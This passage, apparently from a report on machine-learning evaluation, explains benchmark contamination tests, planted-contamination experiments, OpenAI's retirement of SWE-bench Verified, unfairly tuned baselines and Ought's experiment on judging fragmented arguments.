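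For a model that has never trained on the file, the published order is only one random order among others. With N shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order)/(N + 1).

If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than each of 999 shuffles, p is 0.001. The test therefore has a known rate of false alarms. It worked on models with as few as 1.4 billion parameters, test sets of only 1,000 items and files that appeared a few times in the training data. The test requires the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

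An audit of four public models with this method found little evidence of widespread contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to benchmarks in many languages, with a threshold of 0.001, and flagged every model it examined except the base version of Gemma. The benchmarks and models differed, so both results could be right. But the test assumes that the published order is arbitrary. One of the flagged benchmarks, XQuAD, asks several questions about each passage. If the file keeps those questions together, a model may assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one even if it never trained on the benchmark. The test can also miss contamination, because a model that trained on the items separately, or on paraphrases of them, would not have learned the published order.

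Other tests check single items, typically by assuming that a model assigns higher probability to text it has trained on. Some use only the least expected words in each item, where memorisation should show most clearly. The evaluator needs comparable items that the model has certainly not trained on to interpret the result. If the two groups differ in topic or date, the test may detect that difference instead.

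Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten methods for detecting contamination on models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. They trained models on a random half of the questions in six benchmarks and measured how well each method separated that half from the other. At first, several methods reached an AUC of about 0.73, and one that assumes access to data like the training data reached 0.89. After further training of a kind that reasoning models routinely receive, detection became harder on all six benchmarks, but the contaminated models still scored higher. One led its clean counterpart by 5.0 points on average, down from 8.8 before the further training.

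Wang and colleagues instead contaminated a reasoning model after the rest of its training was finished. Its benchmark scores rose sharply, but almost every detection method did little better than guessing. The model had become more confident both on the questions it had trained on and on similar ones it hadn't, which removed the difference these methods rely on.

### How much contamination a test can miss

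A test that finds nothing may simply be weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest contaminated share α that a test is likely to detect. Let m be the number of items tested, and let e be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation among unseen ones. To detect contamination 80% of the time with a 5% rate of false alarms, the share must be at least about

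α = 2.486/(e√m).

If the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.73 corresponds to an e of about 0.88. On 1,000 items, the test can detect contamination if it affects at least about 9% of them. At an AUC of 0.53, e is only 0.11 and the minimum share rises to 74%, so a benchmark could pass with half its items in the training data.

Shihab and colleagues found that the formula is only a rough guide. Measured values of e predicted fairly well how a test's power would grow, but the sample sizes calculated from the formula failed in all nine cases they tried. The formula also requires examples that the model has certainly trained on, which an outsider rarely has for a commercial model. Shihab and colleagues cite a study of 25 models in which existing audits were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%.

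### Rewritten questions and later ones

An evaluator who can see only a model's answers can test for contamination by rewording the questions. If accuracy falls even though the questions still require the same knowledge, the model may have relied on memory of the originals. The evaluator can go further and write a new benchmark of the same kind, as Recht and colleagues did with photographs. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites a private imitation of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which the accuracy of some popular models was up to 13% lower than on the original.

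As with the photographs, the new items may be harder. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, had GPT-4o reword about 100 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional knowledge, and tested six models on the original and reworded questions. Average accuracy fell by 5.1 points on paraphrases and by 7.0 points when the new wording described things indirectly instead of naming them. But GPT-4o did 8.9 points better on its own paraphrases. With so few questions, each model's accuracy has a standard error of about five points. An indirect description also adds a step of reasoning, so some of the 7.0-point fall would happen without any contamination.

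In the same audit, the share of questions flagged depended heavily on the method. A web search found both similar wording and the correct answer online for 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions. Reddy and Karmakar then hid either a wrong answer option or the longest word in each question and asked the models to restore it, which flagged 72.5% of the questions. They compare the models' success with the near-zero chance of picking the right word at random. A good language model can often infer a missing word from the rest of the sentence, so the higher figure reflects both memorization and ordinary language ability. On average, the models restored a wrong option word for word 14.2% of the time, which is harder to explain by guessing, although some wrong options are also predictable. The web search has a different weakness, since a page found online today may never have been in a model's training data.

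Another way to look for contamination is to compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training ended. Suppose a model's training ended in early 2025, and it scores 78% on questions from 2024 but 66% on questions from 2026. The later questions might be harder. An older model whose training ended in 2023 can serve as a control, because neither set existed when it was trained. If the older model scores 60% on the 2024 questions and 55% on the 2026 questions, difficulty accounts for about five of the 12 points, and the other seven may come from exposure.

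This calculation assumes that extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. It also relies on the developers' statements about when training ended, which Angulo and colleagues point out nobody else can verify. New questions may follow old templates, and a model that can search the web may find their answers, so using questions dated after training ended removes only some of the routes to contamination.

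### Planting answers on purpose

To measure how much contamination changes a score, which none of these methods does, researchers plant test items in one model's training data, leave them out of another's and compare the two models' scores. This design applies Roth and Sharma's paired experiment to language models.

Schaeffer and colleagues trained dozens of small language models (34 to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The test set has 5,000 competition problems, and a model must write out a full solution to each. Models trained on up to ten copies scored about as well as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. The largest model was trained on about 6.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and one copy of the test set has 1.4 million. For that model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training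 text, far more than a benchmark would normally take up in a web crawl.

Probabilities responded to contamination much sooner than scores did. After a single copy, almost every model predicted the reference solutions better than a clean model of any size should, according to the trend that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted. Contamination can therefore leave a trace without raising the score, whereas the reasoning models that Wang and colleagues tested had higher scores with almost no trace. Neither a positive nor a negative result from a detector is a good guide to how much contamination has distorted a score.

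The gain in the MATH experiment vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers. It also shrank by a factor of up to 40 when they made the models choose each word more randomly, because one wrong word can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution. They conclude that the models had memorised text without learning mathematics. But models this small solved almost no problems without contamination, so the experiment was unlikely to show any other kind of learning.

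Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, isolated the effect of knowing an answer that no amount of skill could supply. Singh generated 2,048 small programming tasks, each with an arbitrary key and four possible values. A private list determined which value was correct for each key, so a model without the list could only guess. For each kind of task, Singh then trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an existing model. Adapter A learned the answers to half the tasks and adapter B learned the other half. Every task thus had one exposed and one unexposed model, and the effect was the average over tasks of

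accuracy with the adapter that learned the answer − accuracy with the other adapter.

Both sides had the same task and the same amount of training, so neither can explain the difference. The gains below are in percentage points.

| Model and task | Unexposed | Exposed | Gain | Gain after paraphrasing | Gain after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
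| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Most of the gain remained after rewording, unlike in the MATH experiment. The reworded tasks still contained the key that the model had learned to associate with the answer, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues changed the text that their models had memorised. A paraphrase test can therefore miss contamination if the paraphrase keeps the cue the model relies on.

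The size of the gains is weak evidence about real benchmarks. The adapters had trained on each answer 64 times, in two formats, and a model that had fully learned the answers would have scored 100%. The result also depends on how heavily the adapter's weights count, which Singh set separately for each model and type of task. Singh presents the figures as the effect of this treatment, not as an estimate for contamination from the web.

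Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether training a model on duplicates of some benchmark items improves its performance on other items. They split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on both halves and, as a control, on a related benchmark.

| Benchmark and type of duplicate | Before | Duplicated half | Other half | Control, before and after |
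|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, regenerated | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3%, 29.3% |
| MBPP, exact | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP, semantic | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic, exact | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |

On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, scores on both halves rose by about 20 points, so a detector that compared the two halves would find no difference. The model had evidently learned to handle that type of puzzle instead of recalling particular answers. The control score stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues take this as a sign that the improvement was narrow, but Olmo 3 scored little better than chance on the control both before and after. By contrast, semantic duplicates of MBPP also raised the control score by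 11.7 points, which looks more like a real improvement in programming. Paraphrases of ZebraLogic barely helped, and the earlier leak of that benchmark complicates its results.

Spiesberger and colleagues also planted duplicates of half of MuSR's items at the rate they had estimated for Olmo's data, four in every 10,000 examples for each duplicated item. In three models, accuracy on the other half ended 10 to 11 points higher than after clean fine-tuning. For Olmo, part of that gap arose because the clean model got worse during training. The rate was also somewhat artificial, because it came from MBPP, whose exercises resemble everyday code, while the search had found no duplicates of MuSR. With four duplicates for each of the 125 items in the duplicated half, MuSR puzzles made up 5% of the fine-tuning data.

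### Exposure that fades

There is good evidence that the effect of contamination early in training can wear off. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) planted benchmark questions in pretraining data and then continued training on new text. In a model with 124 million parameters, the effect peaked soon after exposure and then shrank, and with enough further training even the effect of 12 repetitions of a question could become insignificant. In OLMo, a larger open model, continuing for 13% of the remaining training time removed 87% of the accuracy gain from contamination. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that fresh text diluted the effect of the copies they planted.

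Developers now train most models on far more text per parameter than these experiments used, so a few copies of a benchmark in an early part of the web crawl may have no measurable effect on the final score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) also suggests that the effect of contamination may be limited. It studied 60 language model benchmarks and found that nearly half could no longer separate the best models. Benchmarks curated by experts stayed useful longer, but keeping the test data private made no such difference. If contamination were the main reason for rising scores, public benchmarks should have stopped separating the best models sooner than private ones. The comparison is observational, though, and private benchmarks may differ from public ones in other ways.

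Most of the experiments that found large effects added benchmark items late in training. Fine-tuning comes near the end, so little training follows that could dilute a leak. It also uses much less data than pretraining, often in the same question-and-answer form as a benchmark. The contaminated reasoning models of Wang and colleagues kept more than half of their advantage through later training. When judging a score, it therefore matters more whether benchmark items were in the fine-tuning data than whether a web crawler once collected them. Developers rarely publish the fine-tuning data or the crawled data.

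### Keeping a benchmark out

A private test set prevents direct copying as long as it stays private. Al-Lawati and colleagues object that outsiders then can't check the results and have to trust whoever holds the questions. Constantly refreshing a benchmark avoids this problem, but it takes a lot of work, and this year's scores don't measure the same thing as last year's.

Marker strings are an easier precaution. A benchmark's creator puts a unique random string in every file, and developers agree to discard any training document that contains it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends strict filtering by such strings and password protection for published test data. The method relies on cooperation at every step. Someone who copies a question into a blog post will probably omit the string, and a paraphrase or synthetic variant will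 not contain it.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing benchmarks in a form that a model can answer but not learn from. When a language model processes a question, each layer computes two lists of numbers for each token, called keys and values, which the model uses to produce its answer. Ordinary training needs the tokens themselves, because the model learns by predicting each token from those before it. The benchmark's author would run the questions through an "anchor" model and publish only the keys and values, one further list of numbers and the correct answers. Other developers would convert the numbers for use in their own models.

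The proposal requires that nobody can practically recover the question, that the model answers as it would have answered the original text, and that the translation works between different models. The first requirement looks hard to meet. A first-layer key depends only on one token and its position, so anyone with the anchor model could calculate the keys for its whole vocabulary and look for matches. If the translation is inaccurate, a low score could reflect a poor translation instead of a weak model. Even if the proposal met all three requirements, it would stop only the direct route into the training data.

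### OpenAI and SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had published in 2024, and advised other developers to do the same. The benchmark has 500 tasks. In each, a model receives a real bug report from a public Python project, and hidden tests check the model's repair. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

The company's first clue was that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description never mentioned. The model's written reasoning referred to the version of the Django web framework that introduced this parameter. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the six months of progress, although the model may have solved some without prior knowledge.

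OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answers and varied its approach to draw out details. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original repair or details of the problem statement. Because GPT-5 could have given away the answers, a separate model checked the strongest cases for such leaks, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. This is convincing evidence that all three models had trained on some of the material, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

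Keeping this benchmark secret could not have protected it, because its tasks came from public projects whose repairs and release notes were online before the benchmark existed. This is the derivative route. OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct repairs or demanded features the description had left out. When a test required a name that the description didn't give, a model that had trained on the original repair had an advantage that better programming could not match.

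OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete repair. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. A reviewer can find such faults by reading a task and its tests, without access to any training data.

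## When does an under-tuned baseline create a false improvement?

Even without leakage, contamination or selection on test data, an experiment can lead to a false conclusion if the researchers tune their own method more than the baseline. Tuning means trying several values for settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, and keeping the values that score best on the validation data. If a team tries many values for its new method and few for the baseline, the new method may score higher even if the two are equally good.

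Suppose the team does all its tuning on validation data and uses the test data only once for each method. Neither test score is inflated, and the improvement would reappear on a fresh test set, because the setting the team found for the new method works better than the one it found for the baseline. The error is crediting the method with a difference that came from unequal tuning. Fresh data would not reveal this error, although it would remove a lead that came from choosing settings by test score. To find the error, a reviewer has to compare how much tuning went into each score, and the final code for the two methods may not show this.

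### Fifty settings against five

Take two equally good methods. For each, a randomly chosen setting has a true accuracy of 80% on average, with a standard deviation σ of one point between settings. The validation set is large enough to identify the best setting reliably. The best of k settings then lies m_k standard deviations above the average, where m_k is the expected maximum used earlier for the best of k test scores. If the team tries 50 settings for its own method and five for the baseline, the expected gain is

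σ × (m_50 − m_5) = 1 × (2.25 − 1.16) ≈ 1.1 points.

A larger test set would not shrink this gain, because σ measures real differences between settings, not chance variation in which items the test contains. The new method also wins with probability 50/55, or 91%, because it has 50 of the 55 settings and all of them come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best.

| Settings tried for the baseline (50 for the new method) | Average false gain | Chance that the new method wins |
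|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 98% |
| 5 | 1.1 points | 91% |
| 10 | 0.7 points | 83% |
| 25 | 0.3 points | 67% |
| 50 | 0 | 50% |

If the baseline is tuned over five settings and the new method over 50, a baseline that is truly one point better would still score slightly lower on average. In the first row, the baseline's only setting is chosen at random. A published default is usually better than a random choice, so it would make the false gain smaller, unless the default came from a very different problem.

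### Old methods, tuned again

Between 2017 and 2020, several groups measured the effect by properly tuning older methods. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared three language model designs. The LSTM dated from 1997, while the Recurrent Highway Network and NAS, a design found by automated search, were recent. They tuned all three with the same automatic tuner and the same limits on model size. The table gives perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

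| Design | Earlier published result (24 to 28 million parameters) | After retuning (24 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. It also won on a second collection of text, with 65.9 against 69.8 for NAS and 75.6 for the Recurrent Highway Network, and was nearly level with the Recurrent Highway Network on a third. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favoured the LSTM. They thought it more likely that the Recurrent Highway Network improved less because its inventors had already tuned it more, which they call "nearly unavoidable during model development". Their own comparison was not perfectly equal either, because they tried the LSTM at three depths and the other designs at one each. They regard gaps smaller than about one point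 as unreliable, so the single-layer LSTM, which scored 59.5 on the Penn Treebank, was level with NAS.

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven versions of the GAN, an image generator that trains one network to produce pictures and another to tell them from real ones. They tried 100 random settings for each version on each of four data sets, with the same network architecture for all but one version. With enough tuning, most versions reached similar scores, and a weaker version could beat a stronger one if its settings were searched more extensively. They found no evidence that any version consistently beat the non-saturating GAN, an early version.

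Their figures show slightly more progress by the newer versions than that summary suggests. They scored each version by how far its images were from real ones, so lower is better. One newer version, WGAN, had a lower average than the non-saturating GAN on all four data sets. The difference was negligible on handwritten digits (6.7 against 6.8) but large on photographs of faces (41.3 against 55.0). Some of the claimed progress therefore remained after equal tuning.

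Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 conference papers that proposed neural networks for recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users. They could reproduce seven of the papers. They then tuned simple baselines, trying 35 settings for each, and in six of the seven comparisons these baselines often beat the neural method. One of the six papers had reported the best settings for its own method but not how the baselines had been tuned. On one of that paper's data sets, recommending the most popular items to everybody put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method.

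A larger version, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), covered 26 papers, 12 of them reproducible, and tried 50 settings for each baseline. Simple methods such as nearest neighbours beat eight of the 12 neural methods. When established linear models were added to the baselines, only one neural method was clearly ahead, and only on one data set. In all but one case the neural methods kept the settings their inventors had reported as best, so nobody knows whether they had been tuned as much as the baselines. The 14 papers that could not be reproduced may also differ from the rest.

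### Numbers copied from paper to paper

A baseline can stay weak for years if later researchers copy its score instead of running it again. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found this in metric learning, which trains a model to place similar images close together. Many papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. Some of the low scores for the contrastive loss seem to come from a single 2016 paper, whose code used only half as many pairs of images as there were images in each batch (16 of the 496 possible pairs for a batch of 32). The same paper set the margin of another classic method, the triplet loss, to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1.

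Most later papers cited these scores. A reviewer who compared such a paper's table with its source would have found that the numbers matched.

Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same pretrained network, the same image processing and 50 rounds of automatic tuning with cross-validation, then averaged ten training runs. They measured how often an image's nearest neighbour showed the same class of object. The best of 12 newer methods beat the contrastive loss by 3.7 points on cars and 3.1 points on products sold online, but trailed it by 0.4 points on birds. The largest relative gain was below 5%, whereas the original papers had claimed gains of more than 100%. Poor tuning was one cause of those claims, but most papers in the field also chose models by test score, and some compared a new method on a stronger network with old methods on a weaker one.

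### Optimizers that were twice as fast

The problem has continued in research on training language models. An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's weights after each batch of text, and the usual choice has long been AdamW. Researchers have proposed alternatives that they claim train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) points out that several of their papers took AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters, a gain as large as most of those claimed for the alternatives.

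They tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately. For each optimizer they varied one setting at a time, kept a change if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until nothing helped. They then measured

speedup = D_AdamW / D_new,

where D_new is the amount of text that the new optimizer trained on and D_AdamW is the amount that AdamW would need to reach the same loss. The highest speedup was about 1.4. The best group of optimizers averaged about 1.3 on models with up to 520 million parameters, and this fell to 1.1 at 1.2 billion. The decline with size is a separate matter from tuning, because AdamW was well tuned at every size. At 1.2 billion parameters the faster training no longer improved results on ten other benchmarks, where the average was 67.0% with an optimizer called Muon and 67.2% with AdamW.

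The paper that introduced Soap, one alternative to AdamW, had tuned its AdamW baseline, and its claim of 1.4 was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. Tuning was not enough for a fair comparison with Sophia, another alternative. The Sophia paper did find the best learning rate for AdamW, but its data-loading code did not fully shuffle the text, which lowered that best rate. With properly shuffled text, Sophia had no significant advantage on models with fewer than 500 million parameters.

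Some gains remain when the baseline is well tuned. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Hyperball, an optimizer modification that holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30% faster than AdamW, while ordinary Muon was about 10% faster. On a public speed benchmark, however, Muon with Hyperball took 3,325 training steps, the same number as tuned Muon without it, and ended with only a slightly lower loss.

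### What AI agents have to beat

An AI agent that searches for better methods can try far more variants than anyone tries for the baseline. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve machine learning algorithms, compares each agent's code with the code it started from, running both on the same hardware for twelve hours each with the same evaluator. The agent therefore can't win by using more computing power in the final run, but these controls don't equalise the earlier search. If an agent tries many versions of the code and nobody tunes the original for the same task, it may win by finding a better learning rate instead of a better algorithm.

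*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) addresses this imbalance by letting the baseline search too. Code evolution systems use a language model to mutate and recombine programs over many generations. The study compared them with simpler procedures, such as asking the model for many independent programs and keeping the best. With equal budgets, at least one simple procedure matched or beat the code evolution system in every setting tested. Anthropic's comparison of agents with human researchers had a similar imbalance, since the agents could revise their ideas after seeing scores and the humans could not.

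Search can also be unequal after training, when one model gets more attempts at each problem than another. Papers on language models often report pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@8 of 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a recurring pattern in which researchers give a newly trained reasoning model many attempts and the original model only one or five. Several prominent gains shrank or disappeared when both models got the same number of attempts.

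### Scores as a function of budget

One remedy is to tune the baseline at least as thoroughly as the new method and to report how both were tuned. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests a statement as simple as "all algorithms were tuned using 30 validation runs". But even when the methods get equal tuning budgets, which one wins may depend on the size of the budget.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, therefore recommend plotting the expected best validation score against the number of settings tried. This requires no extra training if a team has already tried N random settings and kept the scores. Let F(v) be the share of the N scores that are at most v, and F⁻(v) the share strictly below v. The expected best score from n trials is approximately

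Σ v × (F(v)ⁿ − F⁻(v)ⁿ), summed over the observed scores.

The bracketed term is the probability that v is the highest of n scores drawn with replacement from the list. For three trials that scored 70, 74 and 76, the expected best of two is 70 × 1/9 + 74 × 3/9 + 76 × 5/9, or about 74.7.

This estimate is slightly too low, because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Averaging over the three pairs of different trials gives 75.3. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), Tang, Lee and colleagues proved that the original estimator is biased and derived an unbiased one. The bias matters most near the right-hand end of the curve, where n approaches N.

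Dodge and colleagues tried 50 settings each for logistic regression and a neural network that classified the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than ten trials and the neural network did better with more, so a paper could honestly report either as the winner. The researchers also used curves of expected score against number of trials to estimate how much tuning had gone into published results. In a study that introduced a new model for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the new model needed about 20 trials to match its reported score, while the simplest baseline needed only two to match its own. With more tuning, all the models improved substantially and the neural ones scored similarly.

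Readers can draw the curve only if authors report what they tried. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the range searched. If a paper gives only the total number of trials for each method, readers can still conclude that a win by the method with fewer trials would not be reversed by giving it more. If the method with more trials wins, the cause could be the method, the extra trials or both.

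The number of tuning trials needed depends on whether the goal is a good score or a reliable ranking of algorithms. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) studied algorithms that learn to control robots and play games, with up to 200 trials for each algorithm and data set. In tasks with a fixed list of actions, the ranking was fairly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while scores kept rising. In tasks with continuous movements, the best scores had made most of their gains after 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking took longer to settle, so a flat score curve does not prove that a comparison is reliable.

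### Leaving the baseline to somebody else

Researchers have little incentive to improve the method they hope to beat, which is a reason to give the job to a third party. The retuning studies did this after publication, at considerable cost. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, tested whether a language model could do it cheaply. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers on deep learning in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, and asked Claude Opus 5 to build a reasonable baseline for each. It had to write a single script that ran within 30 minutes, without a graphics processor or pretrained models. They measured

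strength = (baseline − trivial) / (published − trivial),

where "trivial" is the score of a rule such as always predicting the most common class. If the trivial rule scores 50% and the published model 90%, a baseline at 88% has a strength of 0.95.

The median strength was 0.955, and in 12 of the 36 studies the typical baseline matched or beat the published model. The new baselines were compared with each paper's best model, not with the baselines it reported, so this result does not show that those 12 papers used weak baselines. Not all the new baselines were simple, since 47 of the 157 successful scripts trained neural networks. The method also worked poorly on six tasks, all with raw inputs such as molecular sequences, where the strength was below 0.5, and 23 of 180 attempts produced no usable predictions. A low strength may therefore mean that the published model is good or that the agent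 failed, but a high strength is a clear reason to question whether the more complex model is needed.

A third party can also unfairly favor the old method by tuning it on the new paper's data with more trials than the new method had. Ellington and colleagues reduced this risk by reporting the median of five independent attempts rather than the best.

### What should be equal?

Giving two methods identical settings is often unfair. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would handicap at least one of them.

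Giving each method the same number of trials is better, but it favours methods with few settings. A grid of fifty trials can test about seven values of each setting if a method has two settings, but fewer than two values of each if it has eight. Lucic and colleagues accept this advantage because practitioners also have limited time for tuning, and a method that is easy to tune is more useful to them. That reasoning works when the claim is about which method a user with limited time should choose. To show that one idea is better than another when both are at their best, researchers need to keep tuning both until further trials stop helping, as in the optimizer study. The method with more settings will need more trials.

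Trials also differ in how long they take. In the sentiment example, one run took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor and 39 seconds for the neural network on a graphics processor, so ten trials of the network took as long as 250 of logistic regression. A time limit corrects for this but creates other differences. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark for biomedical tables, gives every model the same number of hours and notes that the searches are still not equally exhaustive, so it also reports how many settings each model attempted and completed. Programs may also apply the limit differently. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) compared three systems that build models automatically, and found that two treated the "budget" as a strict time limit while its own system used it only to decide whether to start another round. Reporting the time each system used would have shown this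 difference.

Which optimizer performs better can depend on whether the comparison uses equal training data or equal training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two image classifiers, with 23 candidate settings for each optimizer. With equal training data, Muon had the lower average validation loss on all four tasks. With equal training time, Muon kept its lead on images, but AdamW was 3 to 7% better on language because Muon processed data less than half as fast. This ranking could change with faster code or larger models.

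A small search also hurt Muon's results more than AdamW's. With one candidate picked at random, Muon's expected loss was 13.7% above the best in its pool, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With ten candidates, the gaps were 0.7% for Muon and 0.1% for AdamW. Akhtar and colleagues warn that equal numbers of candidates do not guarantee equal coverage of the possible settings or equal tuning time.

Experience is the hardest thing to equalise between a baseline and a new method. A popular baseline may come with defaults that thousands of people have improved over many years, and the new paper's count of trials doesn't include that work. This can put the new method at an unfair disadvantage. But defaults lose much of their value on a different problem. Melis and colleagues tuned a single-layer LSTM on one collection of text, then used the same settings on another, where its perplexity was 76.3. Tuning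 on the second collection lowered it to 65.9, a larger difference than that between any two of the designs they were comparing.

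## What do reviewers miss when they see only part of an experiment?

Unequal tuning, leakage and selection on test data can each leave every step of an experiment looking correct. Reviewers might still suspect such a fault from hints in a paper, or miss it even with the complete record. In related studies, people judged single steps of an argument, AI auditors read papers with and without their logs, and programs checked proofs and code in pieces.

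### One step of an argument about a film

In 2020, Ought tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell true claims from false ones. The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure either that the claim was true or that it was false. They then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

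The judges did not see the full review. One might receive the main claim and its subclaims, and estimate how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Another might receive a single subclaim with its quotations. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

A step passed if a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates reached a chosen threshold. A low percentile gives the most sceptical judges more influence.

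The analysis covered 2,722 judgments and 49 argument trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Ought evaluated each tree at three depths. For each depth, it chose the settings with the highest recall (the share of true claims accepted) that kept precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) above 80%.

| Depth and material | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: the claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
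| 1: the claim with quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2: the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth two, the judges' combined verdict was to accept ten true claims and one false one, and to reject 14 other true ones. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

These results are too favourable, because Ought fitted the settings on the same 49 trees that it used to score them. The first row gives some idea of how much fitting can help. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, but with fitted settings their accuracy was 0.55 and their precision was perfect, although that precision was based on only two accepted claims. Ought also listed three other settings for depth two, with accuracies of 0.55, 0.59 and 0.67 and precisions of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.90. It called the method brittle because judges disagreed widely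 about the same step.

The experiment suggests that people who see only fragments can recognise some bad arguments. Ought could not tell whether dividing the argument further, from depth one to depth two, helped.

### Missing evidence

Ought examined the nine false claims that passed at a middle setting. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked that part of a claim had no support. Eight also involved steps that were too complex, so at least seven had both problems.

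One false claim was that a critic was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The subclaims established that the critic discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the critic wanted its politics to spread. The critic actually valued the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point out this gap, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no quotation from the review stated what was missing.

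Unreported runs are another kind of missing evidence, and they are harder to notice. Ought's judges had the full wording of the claim and could have checked whether each part had support, but the files from the best of 20 runs don't show that the other 19 took place.

Another kind of error in Ought's experiment is a closer match. A quotation can support a false claim until the judge reads the rest of the text. One review called a group of activists "kids" and "brats", which made it plausible that they were in high school, but elsewhere it mentioned that one was a college graduate. Ought describes such cases as

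P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1,
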